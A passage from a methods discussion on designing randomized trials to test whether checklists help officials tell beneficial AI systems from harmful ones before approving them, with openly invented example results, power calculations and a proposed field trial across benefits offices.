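To test whether a checklist improves decisions, researchers need cases with known outcomes, like the students in Dawes's example. For AI, they could collect 40 systems that organizations have already tried and measured against a baseline, 20 that did more good than harm and 20 that did the reverse. An independent panel would sort the systems by rules fixed in advance and remove the names.

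Officials who make such decisions at work would then decide what to do with each system, using only the evidence available before its launch. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups:

1. discussion without a checklist
2. a checklist made up mostly of process questions
3. a checklist made up mostly of outcome questions

All three groups would get the same amount of time, so that people with a checklist couldn't do better just by thinking for longer. Each official would start with the supplier's sales document and could request five of 20 further documents, such as a trial report or a summary of complaints. This would test whether a checklist makes people look for evidence they would otherwise have ignored, which is one of its main purposes.

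The researchers would have to count good systems refused as well as harmful ones approved. These invented results show why:

| Group | Good systems approved (of 20) | Harmful systems approved (of 20) | Right decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 16 | 12 | 24 |
| Process questions | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| Outcome questions | 16 | 6 | 30 |

Here the process questions make officials more cautious about every system, but their decisions are correct no more often than before. These questions would look successful in a study that counted only harmful approvals. The outcome questions, by contrast, help officials tell harmful systems from the others.

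Officials could also delay a system or approve it with conditions, and the panel would use the records to score those choices by their likely results. Limiting the benefits model to simple applications would be a good decision if nearly all its uncaught errors were in complicated ones. The panel should weigh mistakes by their consequences, because approving a system that leads to evictions is worse than refusing one that saves a few minutes.

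The trial would need roughly 50 officials in each group, each deciding ten cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one group that decides 60% of cases correctly and another that decides 70% correctly. This assumes that officials differ only modestly in skill at the task. The trial would be smaller than the study on the impact card, but finding 40 systems with trustworthy results would be much harder.

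The 40 cases in this trial would lean toward systems that once looked promising, because organizations have no results for systems they refused outright. Researchers could reduce this problem by including models that ran in the background without affecting anyone. The officials would also have no backlog to clear and no promises to their superiors to keep, so a checklist that worked in the trial might fail under pressure at work.

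A field trial could test the better of the two checklists under that pressure. A government that planned to require the checklist in 60 benefits offices could introduce it in 30 randomly chosen offices first. Researchers would then recheck 1,000 final decisions from every office, including offices that had refused or delayed an AI system. Because they would be comparing whole offices, they would not need to know what each refused system would have done. The effects of refusing it would already be included in the office's results.

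The government could instead introduce the checklist a few offices at a time, in random order, until all of them had it. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* explains this "stepped wedge" design, which was used in a trial in Norway. The regional ethics committee there treated the trial as service improvement and required neither research ethics approval nor patients' consent. A government should still get its own ethical review before experimenting with people's benefits. Having offices stop using the checklist partway through would be a poor design because officials would remember the questions.

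A checklist's effect could also change with use, as officials learn what to look for or start copying old answers. In Uttar Pradesh, part of the improvement in practices had disappeared by the 12th month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) records whether trials of algorithms measure changes over time, and a checklist trial should measure them too.

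The field trial would be expensive because rechecking 60,000 files at ten minutes each would take 10,000 hours. If error rates typically differ by 1.5 percentage points between offices, the trial could reliably detect a fall only if it were at least about 1.2 points, such as from 6% to 4.8%. Measuring every office's error rate beforehand would make the comparison more precise, but the government should run the cheaper trial first and skip the field trial if neither checklist helps officials tell good systems from harmful ones.
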